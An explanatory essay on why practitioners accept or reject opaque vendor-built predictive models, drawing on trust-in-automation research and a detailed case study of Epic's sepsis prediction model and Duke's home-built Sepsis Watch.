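# Vendor-built predictive models and practitioner trust: why opaque products are accepted or rejected

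## Vendor models, opacity and trust

A vendor model is a predictive model that a supplier designs and maintains for customers to use. It takes in data that the customer already collects, such as a patient's blood tests, the vibration of a pump or the structure of a candidate drug. It returns a score or a category, such as the risk that the patient will be back in hospital within a month, the chance that the pump will fail, or a classification of the drug as toxic or harmless. Hospitals, refineries, factories, laboratories and insurers buy such models. Suppliers often withhold the formula, the data behind it or the results of their own tests, so users have to decide how far to rely on something they cannot inspect. Some of these products are ignored or switched off, while others are used routinely. A common explanation for the failures is that trained people will not trust a black box.

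### Buyers and users

The supplier builds the model, updates it and decides what to reveal. The buyer is the organisation that signs the contract, which in practice means an executive, an IT department or a committee. The practitioner is the trained person whose work the prediction should inform, such as a nurse, plant operator, process engineer, toxicologist or actuary. A regulator may demand evidence before a sale or have no say at all.

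Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals and found that 69% used predictive AI in 2025. Of those hospitals, 74% had models from the supplier of their electronic health record (the software that holds patients' charts), 68% had models from other outside firms and 55% had some of their own. Hospitals with a record system from Epic, the market leader, were 21 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than hospitals with other systems, after adjustment for size, ownership, finances and other characteristics. One reading is that many hospitals get their models through a purchase they made for other reasons, without first having to persuade practitioners.

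Much of the vetting also happens away from the bedside. According to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a brief from the US government's health information technology office (ONC), 66% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 made a dedicated committee or task force accountable for evaluating it. Department heads had that duty at 60% of hospitals, a senior executive at 55% and IT staff at 41%. Clinicians may well sit on the committees, but the nurse who gets a model's alerts usually had no part in choosing the model.

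This is why anyone using the word "adoption" needs to specify the stage. An organisation can buy a model without switching it on, switch it on without staff looking at its output, or have staff who look at the output without acting on it. A hospital counts as an adopter in both surveys even if its nurses dismiss every alert.

A hospital's purchase of a model is also no evidence that anyone tested it on local patients. In the ONC survey, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI had tested at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% had tested all or most. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) summarised work by the health policy researcher Paige Nong and colleagues, who found local testing more common at hospitals that had developed their own models. Testing therefore seems to be least common where hospitals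 know least about how a model was developed. The researchers suggested that a hospital might skip local testing because of cost, a lack of technical staff or the absence of a financial incentive, or because it underestimates the possible harm or believes that nobody requires testing.

### Three kinds of opacity

People who call a product a black box can mean different things. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), separated three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company chooses not to show the formula, the data or the test results. The second is the reader's lack of training in code and statistics. The third, which can be called inscrutability, comes from the models themselves. A system that has learned from huge amounts of data may combine its inputs in ways that no person can follow, even with expertise and complete access.

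Each of the three kinds of opacity can occur without the others. A risk score that adds up points for ten familiar measurements is simple, but it is still secret if the supplier won't disclose it. A neural network remains inscrutable even when its code and weights are published. A ward nurse may not understand a regression table that an actuary reads at a glance. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) point out in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* that even simple types of model, such as linear models and decision trees, become hard for people to understand when they have very many variables or branches.

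Each form of opacity has its own remedy. Disclosure ends secrecy, but an inscrutable model also has to be replaced with a simpler one or given a post hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for an output after it is produced. Users who lack training need teaching, or a colleague who can translate. The forms can also make each other worse, as when secrecy shuts out people who might have been able to probe an inscrutable model. Price and Rai (2021), two legal scholars, argue that openness matters especially in machine learning because the results can be counterintuitive, and outsiders have to scrutinise them closely to tell a real discovery from a spurious correlation.

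### What suppliers can disclose, and why they hold back

Disclosure comes in layers, and a supplier can be generous with one and silent on the next.

| Layer | What it contains | What a customer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The event the model predicts, its intended users, uses to avoid | Spot a use outside the design |
| Inputs | The variables the model reads | Notice a variable that the site records late or badly |
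| Training data | Where, when and from whom the data came | Judge how far local patients, machines or buildings resemble them |
| Formula | The equation and its weights, or the trained model itself | Recompute an output and look for faults |
| Test results | Accuracy on data the supplier chose | Compare products before buying |
| Local performance | Accuracy at the customer's own site | Decide whether to switch the model on, and how to set it |
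| Reason for one output | The inputs that pushed this score up or down | Check a single alert against what the practitioner knows |

US rules for prediction tools in hospital record systems already address several of these layers. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health technology association HIMSS, lists required items including the developer, the funding source, the output, the intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data.

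Local performance differs from the other layers because the customer can often measure it alone. Anyone who keeps a model's predictions and records what later happened can work out how often the model was right, without access to the formula. Parallel running builds this record by having the model predict alongside existing practice, without anyone acting on its predictions.

Suppliers give four main reasons for withholding information about their models, and the obvious one is copying. A rival who obtained the training data and the trained model could offer the same product without paying for the years of work behind it, and Price and Rai note that secrecy gives unusually strong competitive protection in machine learning. *Trust, but Verify* (2020), a white paper from the Duke-Margolis health policy centre, adds logistical, technical and legal reasons, and observes that concern over privacy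 and security rules can reinforce the incentive to keep training data proprietary. Gaming is a worry wherever the people being scored can change their inputs. For example, a claimant who knew the weights in an insurer's fraud model could write a claim to avoid being flagged. Suppliers also worry about liability, because a plaintiff's lawyer can put a frank written list of a model's known failures before a court.

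These reasons for secrecy apply to different parts of a product. A vendor that fears copying has good reason to hide the formula and the training data but little reason to hide test results, since a competitor cannot rebuild a model from its error rate. Gaming is not a concern for a model of pump failure, because a pump cannot change its behavior to get a better prediction. The remaining motives for hiding poor test results are liability and embarrassment, which customers have good reason to find the least acceptable.

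### Trust and reliance

A practitioner who ignores a model may distrust it or may simply be busy. *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by University of Iowa engineers Lee and See of research on how people work with automatic systems, distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is behaviour, such as following an output, checking it, ignoring it or turning the system off. Workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the system and the person's confidence in their own skill all affect whether trust leads to reliance, so an operator can trust a controller but not have time to switch it on.

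Lee and See judge reliance by whether trust matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not notice that their navigation system had failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefits. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. By that standard, a ward is right to switch off a bad model, and a product's wide use is not evidence that it deserves to be widely used.

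Lee and See base trust on performance (what the system does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Keeping the formula secret removes most of the process basis but leaves much of the performance basis, because practitioners can still see whether last week's warnings came true. Performance is easier to check for a model that only issues warnings than for one that moves valves, because operators can watch warnings without obeying them but can judge an automatic controller only while it is in charge. Operators who distrust a controller may therefore never use it, see it work or come to trust it again.

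In the experiments in their review, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant error, and people kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. This suggests that users don't need a full account of how the automation works, but do need to know where it fails.

Trust can also depend on what other people say about a model. In one experiment, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred cancelled this effect. Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 people working on machine learning at 20 companies and found that efforts to make models understandable served partly to build trust among coworkers. A practitioner may accept a model because someone they respect has vouched for it. This is sensible if that person has checked the model, but it is dangerous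 otherwise.

### Measuring how good a model is

Whether trust is appropriate depends on how good the model is, and no single number is enough to judge that. The most quoted measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model gives a random true case a higher score than a random non-case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers built it on data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. In an external validation, which tests a model on data from a place or time not used to build it, ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019.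 Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but even a woman at extreme risk would then be advised against advanced surgery. The change would destroy the model's calibration. When a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the cases it scores at 20% turn out to be true.

To turn scores into alerts, somebody has to choose a threshold. Sensitivity is then the share of true cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone. Neither answers the question a nurse or operator has when an alert goes off, which is how likely it is to be real. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends on prevalence, the share of all cases in which the event occurs:

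PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The top line of the formula counts the true alerts, and the bottom line counts all alerts. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* (Ying, Maguire and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a remote reading of eye images for a disease of premature babies, with a sensitivity of 83.7% and a specificity of 86.8%. With these figures, the formula shows that 73% of alerts are real at a prevalence of 30%, but only 25% at 5% prevalence and 6% at 1%, for the same test. Such variation is plausible, since the rate of serious disease in the study that supplied the data ranged from 8.8% in one neonatal unit to 29.7% in another.

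The positive predictive value (PPV) a supplier reports from one site is a poor guide to the PPV at another. People most want warnings of rare events, but even a fairly good model's alerts for these are mostly false alarms. Staff who see enough false alarms may stop responding, which is known as alert fatigue.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alert leads to. For ADNEX, doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated that way. Clinicians from different countries put the reasonable threshold anywhere from 5% to 40%. Van Calster and colleagues therefore hold that no AUC value makes a model useful, because the AUC doesn't account for the decision or the consequences of getting it wrong.

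### The claim and its rivals

*Adoption of Predictive Analytics*, a research proposal by Hosanagar at the Wharton School, makes the usual claim that lack of interpretability hurts adoption because managers do not trust a system whose decision process they do not understand. The proposal gives no evidence for this premise, but it is reasonable, and Lee and See also expect people to trust automation more readily when they can understand its algorithms. If the premise also holds for practitioners and for models kept secret, opening up a model should increase reliance even if its accuracy stays the same, and a closed product should struggle to gain adoption even if it performs well.

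Poor local accuracy alone may explain many rejections of opaque products. A model that performed well on the vendor's data can perform badly on a new site's patients or machines, and users learn this from its mistakes. Lee and See report that estimates of the reliability below which trust drops quickly range from 60% to 90%, depending on the system and setting. A practitioner who has watched a tool fail repeatedly has reason to drop it even if the vendor publishes the formula.

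Other products fit badly with the work. Some show the score on a screen that nobody opens, or require several extra steps in the middle of a busy shift, so the effort of using the score outweighs the benefit even for someone who believes it. A correct prediction can also leave staff with nothing to do differently. A sepsis alert for a patient who is already on antibiotics changes no decision, and neither does a warning about a pump that the plant cannot stop until the next scheduled shutdown.

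Liability can also make practitioners reluctant to use a model, apart from its effect on the supplier, because the person who signs the chart or runs the unit will be held responsible for the outcome. Lee and See describe an experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which people could hand over a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same program ran the pump in both cases, but trust had more influence on the decision to delegate when people thought they were delegating to a machine. One possible reason is that people feel they share responsibility with a colleague but bear it alone when they work with a machine.

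These rival explanations partly depend on opacity, which makes the claim harder to test. A supplier that hides its test results makes it easier for an inaccurate model to reach the ward, and a practitioner who cannot give a reason for following an output has more to fear from a lawsuit. The most informative cases are those where the factors vary separately: a secret model that performs well, an open one that performs badly, or the same closed product at two sites that differ only in the model's accuracy or in local routine.

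## The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection, in which the patient's organs start to fail. It plays a part in about one in three deaths in US hospitals. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids, and they need to act quickly. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. But the early symptoms are vague, and many patients who have them turn out to have something else. A tool that picked out septic patients a few hours before their doctors did could save many lives. Hospitals also have reason to want one because federal agencies judge them on their sepsis rates.

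Epic released a tool of this kind, the Epic Sepsis Model, to users of its record system in 2018. By 2021 the model had 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals between them. Dutta and colleagues think it may be the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care.

### How the first version worked

The original model is a penalised logistic regression, a relatively simple predictive model. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. "Penalised" means that the fitting procedure keeps the weights small, which reduces the influence of quirks in the training data. The inputs come from the patient's record. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) lists demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data. The medications include antibiotics, which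 turned out to matter a lot.

Epic built the model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic suggests an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and each hospital picks its own. At the two Houston hospitals that Ostermayer and colleagues studied, a pop-up interrupted nurses and doctors when they opened the chart of a patient with a score of 6 or more.

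Epic's documentation, available only through a customer login, reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The model also had some early support from a user. In *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019), Bennett and colleagues found that it predicted sepsis "moderately accurately" at five hospitals, and better than the early-warning score those hospitals already had.

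### The Michigan validation

Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, licensed the model from Epic. Karandeep Singh, a professor there, chaired its committee on machine learning tools and became curious about vendors that disclosed little about their products' performance, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. In 2021 he and his colleagues published what they described as the first independent validation of the model.

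The researchers tested the model without needing its formula. They compared the scores it had produced for 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospitalisations, between December 2018 and October 2019, with what happened to those patients. They left out hospitalisations in which staff could have received a real alert, so their figures describe the alerts that the model would have sent.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) and missed 1,709 of the septic patients (67%).

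These counts are enough to work out the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are real:

- Septic patients flagged: 2,552 − 1,709 = 843
- All patients flagged: 6,971
- PPV: 843 / 6,971 = 12%

With a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a prevalence of 6.6%, the general formula gives (0.33 × 0.066) / (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934), which is again 12%. A patient picked at random had a 6.6% chance of sepsis, so the chance after an alert was less than twice as high. Patients without an alert still had a 5.4% chance, so the absence of an alert gave nurses little reassurance.

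Over the study's 319 days, the model would have flagged an average of about 22 new patients a day. Fewer than three of them would have had sepsis, and another five septic patients a day would have gone unflagged. A nurse who checked one newly flagged patient per shift would find a case of sepsis about once every eight shifts. The model also rescores patients constantly, which adds to the workload. Healthcare Innovation reports the team's estimate that clinicians who reassessed a patient every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, would do 109 assessments for each case they found.

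The team also checked how much the alerts would have added to ordinary care. Of the 843 septic patients above the threshold, 660 received timely antibiotics anyway, meaning before sepsis set in or within three hours afterwards. An alert might have helped the other 183, or one for every 38 patients flagged. About 40% of the septic patients the model missed, some 680 people, also did not receive timely antibiotics. The model would therefore have flagged only a fifth of the roughly 870 patients without timely treatment, a smaller share than it flagged of septic patients in general.

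### Epic's reply

Epic objected to the threshold. In a statement reported by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that a score of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, while a higher threshold would spare ward nurses and attending physicians many false positives. It said each hospital has to balance missed cases against false positives for each type of user. Epic also counted the 183 patients in its favour, since clinicians might otherwise have missed them.

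The 12% figure depends on the alert threshold, but the threshold of 6 is within the range Epic recommends. At 6 the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and a higher threshold would have missed more. Changing the threshold would not have affected the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

Epic also objected to the Michigan team's complaint about an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". It said in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* that administrators can see the model's full formula and inputs on their own systems, and that customers can find its accuracy figures and training details on Epic's website.

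This answers part of the complaint. The model was closed to the public and to researchers at hospitals without Epic, but much less so to the organisations that paid for it. A ward nurse, unlike an administrator, may never have known that the formula was available. Michigan did not know how accurate the model was on its own patients, and no supplier's document could have supplied that information. According to Fierce Healthcare, an editorial published with the study made a similar point, that health systems should employ data scientists to test such models, just as they employ clinicians to adapt national guidelines.

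### Who counts as a case

Epic's AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 and Michigan's of 0.63 could both be correct, because they measured different things. Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments assign in different ways. Epic had also set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh objected that the model had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, although a warning is meant to catch what they miss.

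Michigan counted a patient as septic if the case met either the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or a combination of diagnosis codes, signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. That is closer to what a hospital cares about, though there is no agreed definition to appeal to. Dutta and colleagues show how much the choice matters. They ran a later version of the model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in Massachusetts, and scored the same 198,494 encounters against three standard definitions:

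- Sepsis-3, which researchers use most, looks for suspected infection together with organ dysfunction. It gave 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89.
- The CDC's surveillance definition asks for sustained antibiotic treatment as well. It gave 3,881 cases and an AUC of 0.85.
- SEP-1, the basis of US quality reporting, rests on signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. It gave 2,366 cases and an AUC of 0.94.

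A vendor could raise its reported AUC from 0.85 to 0.94 by changing the definition of sepsis, without changing the model. The highest AUC did not come with the most reliable alerts. At thresholds that balanced sensitivity against specificity, 11.4% of alerts were correct under Sepsis-3 but only 6.8% under SEP-1, where cases were rarer. Customers can therefore learn very little from test results unless they know which definition the vendor used.

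### Warnings that came after the doctor

A second Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), suggests that even 0.63 overstated the model's performance. It covered 77,582 hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the septic cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis) before the patient formally met the criteria for sepsis. An alert after such an order gives the doctor no new information, so the study measured the model's performance three times, each time with a stricter cut-off for which scores to count.

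| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any order that suggested suspicion of sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

At the strictest cut-off, the model's positive predictive value was 5%, about the same as picking patients at random, since 4.9% of them had sepsis.

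The model's inputs are probably the reason. If a model counts antibiotics towards the risk of sepsis, its score rises when a doctor who suspects an infection prescribes them. Researchers call this label leakage because the input already contains part of the answer. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, who led the work, says she suspects that some of the data encodes clinicians' suspicion, "perhaps unintentionally". The results for different orders fit her account. The AUC was still 0.61 when the researchers used only scores up to the first order for fluids, but it fell to 0.53 when they used only scores up to the first blood culture, which doctors tend to order when they strongly suspect sepsis.

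Leakage explains only part of the drop, because any model has less data early in a stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out everything that clinicians had ordered. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before the first order. Perhaps more than half of the drop in Epic's model therefore reflects sparse early data or the difficulty of the task. Even so, Epic's model outperformed the simple one by only 0.02 before the criteria were met, and it had no lead before the first order.

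### The same model at other hospitals

Later studies found similar weaknesses at hospitals outside Michigan. Lyons and colleagues tested the model at nine hospitals in one network, on more than 800,000 encounters between 2020 and 2022. The AUC at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. At the two hospitals with the most sepsis (12% of encounters), it was close to guessing, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients.

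Ostermayer and colleagues followed 145,885 emergency department encounters at two county hospitals in Houston during 2023, while the alert was live. Within a six-hour window, it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, compared with 1.3% for an alert the researchers fired at random, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. Half of the alerts for septic patients came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes, so clinicians had little to gain from the alert.

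Hospitals deciding whether to buy the model usually have a cheaper alternative. NewYork-Presbyterian, for example, was considering Epic's score as a replacement for its existing alerts, which were based on the SIRS criteria, a short set of rules about signs of inflammation such as temperature and heart rate. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) uses 85,160 encounters from eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals to show that the algorithm with the higher AUC can give worse results for the system as a whole. The number of alerts staff have time to answer also matters, and a threshold based on risk alone doesn't account for it.

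In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) reviewed the sepsis model alongside Epic's other predictive tools. They pooled results from 22 external validations published up to August 2025 and compared them with Epic's own figures.

| Epic tool | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC from outside studies |
|---|---|---|
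| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The three studies pooled in the sepsis estimate provide less independent evidence than they appear to, because two cover overlapping periods at Michigan and the third supplies nine of the eleven sites. The results also vary so much between sites that the average is a poor forecast for any one hospital. Still, every outside figure is lower than Epic's. The gap is trivial for the deterioration tool and large for three others, and a customer reading only Epic's documentation could not have known which tools had the large gaps.

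In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic responded that most of these studies concern its first generation of models and that hospitals can adapt its current sepsis model to their own patients.

### The second version

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, a large set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Version 2 is much harder to follow than version 1. An administrator with enough patience could recompute a version 1 score by hand, but nobody could gain any insight by working through version 2's hundreds of branching rules.

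The updated model still works better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Each system had first tuned the model to local data, and the team set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases. Two of the researchers, Singh and Andrew Wong, had also worked on the 2021 validation.

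| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | PPV | Median warning before clinicians acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

On the same patients, version 1 had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%. The new model also kept most of its accuracy, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed any suspicion. Epic therefore seems to have largely repaired the worst fault of version 1. These results call for some caution because the alerts were live. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as a case only if someone orders cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help make the patient count as a case.

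Mass General Brigham avoided that problem by running the model in parallel, with the scores hidden from clinicians. Dutta and colleagues found that accuracy under Sepsis-3 did not fall for scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for scores from before the first lactate test.

False alarms remain the main weakness. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis over a 12-hour horizon. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, explain why such figures look much worse than the headline AUC. Most validations take the highest score from a patient's stay and check whether that patient became septic. A nurse, however, gets alerts one at a time and wants to know whether each one means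 sepsis is likely soon. At three Tufts-system hospitals in Massachusetts that ran version 2 without local tuning, the AUC was 0.86 by the usual method and 0.62 when the researchers checked whether each score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. Muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy for alert fatigue, lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later true alerts.

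### Whether patients did better

Accuracy matters because it can lead to earlier treatment, but the evidence that the alert speeds treatment is mixed. The strongest evidence favours Epic. MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial of the first version in its emergency department, sending the alert to pharmacists as well as to doctors and nurses. Patients got antibiotics sooner and had better outcomes, without an increase in harmful treatment, according to Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

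Two studies report fewer deaths. Cull and colleagues compared patients before and after Prisma Health in South Carolina introduced an alert based on the model, and found 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis. Dutta and colleagues doubt this result because the study identified sepsis from billing codes. A hospital running a sepsis campaign tends to diagnose more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment hasn't improved.

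The other study, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, appeared as a preprint in 2026. It covers 101,138 inpatient encounters in one health system, 14,254 of them after the score became visible to clinicians in August 2024. The researchers used models trained on the earlier period to estimate what would have happened without the score. Mortality was 1.21%, compared with an expected 1.82%, and antibiotic use was 43.5%, compared with an expected 47.0%. The lower antibiotic use is welcome because critics had feared that false alarms would increase it.

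The alert was probably not the only cause of the fall in deaths. The fall amounts to a third of all inpatient deaths, and sepsis plays a part in only about a third of hospital deaths. To cause the whole fall, the alert would have had to prevent nearly every death that involved sepsis. The later period also ran only from August to December, and the study had no comparison hospital that went without the score over the same months.

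### What clinicians did with the alerts

There is little evidence on how nurses and doctors responded to the alert. The validation studies compare scores with outcomes but do not report how many alerts staff read, dismissed or acted on. The Michigan team inferred a "large burden of alert fatigue" from the number of alerts and did not observe fatigue directly. In Houston, clinicians treated 3,180 septic patients for whom no alert had appeared, so they were clearly not waiting for the alert before treating. The clearest account of staff welcoming the alert comes from MetroHealth, where the physician Yasir Tarabichi said in ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* that pharmacists appreciated it most because it made them feel closer to the doctors' decisions.

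Opacity does not seem to have been the reason clinicians rejected the model in any of these cases. MetroHealth's staff used the first version to good effect, though they had no more access to its workings than anyone else. They worked in an emergency department, where Dutta and colleagues found the later version most accurate (an AUC of 0.90, against 0.76 in intensive care), and the alert reached people who could act on it. Where the model disappointed, the best explanation is that its warnings came too late. A doctor who has already ordered a blood culture gains nothing from an alert, even if she understands the formula. False alarms are the next best explanation.

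Epic's secrecy did harm when hospitals were deciding whether to switch the model on. The model's billing-code definition of sepsis and its use of antibiotics as an input were warning signs that more outsiders might have spotted if Epic had published its documentation. Three years passed between the model's release and the Michigan paper, and the paper did not end the model's use. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still running the first version and 95 were using the second, according to Epic's figures in Wong and colleagues.

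## Risk models built inside hospitals

Some hospitals build their own predictive models, which helps to separate secrecy from other causes of distrust. When a hospital owns the model, no supplier is withholding the formula, the training data or the test results. If secrecy causes the distrust, practitioners should trust home-built models more readily than bought ones. A home-built model can still be impossible to understand, so these cases also show how practitioners treat such a model when its makers work in the same hospital.

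### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had already tried automatic warnings for patients who were getting worse. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that the warnings caused a lot of alarm fatigue and did not improve outcomes. Sepsis treatment was also slow. Over six months in 2018, only 51% of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department received antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture within three hours. In 2015, clinicians had proposed a project on early detection. They found no validated machine learning model for emergency patients, so they built one with Duke's data scientists. It went live in November 2018 as Sepsis Watch.

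The model is a recurrent neural network, a type of deep learning suited to data that arrive over time. Every hour it combines fixed facts about a patient, such as age and past illnesses, with the latest vital signs, laboratory results and medications. It then scores, from 0 to 1, the risk that the patient will meet Duke's criteria for sepsis in the next four hours. The team developed the model using data from 42,000 hospital stays.

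Sepsis Watch gives no reasons for its scores, and Duke's clinical leaders accepted this. They put positive predictive value first and were willing to give up interpretability for better performance. Sepsis has many causes, but the treatment is largely the same for all of them, so the leaders thought an explanation would add little. The score also served only as a prompt to look at the patient more closely.

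Rapid response nurses, who usually help with patients who suddenly get worse anywhere in the hospital, did the monitoring. One nurse per shift watched the emergency department on a tablet, where each patient appeared as a coloured card. Black meant that the patient already met the criteria for sepsis, and red meant high risk. For either colour, the nurse read the patient's chart and phoned the emergency physician. If the physician agreed that sepsis was likely, the nurse kept checking until staff had completed the tests and given the antibiotics. Physicians therefore got a call from a colleague who knew the case instead of another pop-up.

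Duke ran its sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, in parallel for three months before launch. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases, and the team set the threshold so that one nurse could keep up with the alerts. On an average day, about 14 patients met the sepsis criteria and another 7 were at high risk. In the last four weeks, the statisticians and developers had little contact with front-line staff. Clinicians who had helped with the design promoted Sepsis Watch to their peers as a home-grown solution, and the team never used the term "artificial intelligence" in its communications. The project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting the work of students and trainees.

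Sendak and colleagues conclude that building trust took much more than showing clinicians the model's accuracy on test data. Hospital leaders responded to statistics, while front-line clinicians cared most about individual cases. The developers also had to avoid seeming to tell physicians how to do their work. On this view, institutional arrangements can substitute in large part for an explanation. A physician has less need to know why the network flagged a patient if a nurse has read the chart and can discuss the clinical signs.

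The argument is plausible, but it comes from the team that built the system, and Duke introduced all of these measures together, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. *Repairing Innovation*, a report by Elish and Watkins for the research institute Data & Society, is somewhat more independent. It describes how the new system disrupted working relationships in the hospital and how nurses then had to repair them. Foundations paid for the institute's evaluation, according to the acknowledgements in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), while Duke Health paid for Sepsis Watch. But Elish is also a co-author of the Duke team's paper.

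### What Duke's nurses and physicians thought

The nurses liked Sepsis Watch more than the physicians did. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) is based on interviews with eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians in early 2019. The nurses thought it was more accurate than the early-warning score they had used before, and they trusted it more as they saw its predictions come true. Members of both groups said they didn't know enough about machine learning to judge whether the model was valid.

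One physician complained that two of their patients had gone to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch. Another said that every call was disruptive, and even less helpful when it contained no new information. A third had noticed that a call came about an hour after any blood culture order, and concluded that the model gave cultures too much weight.

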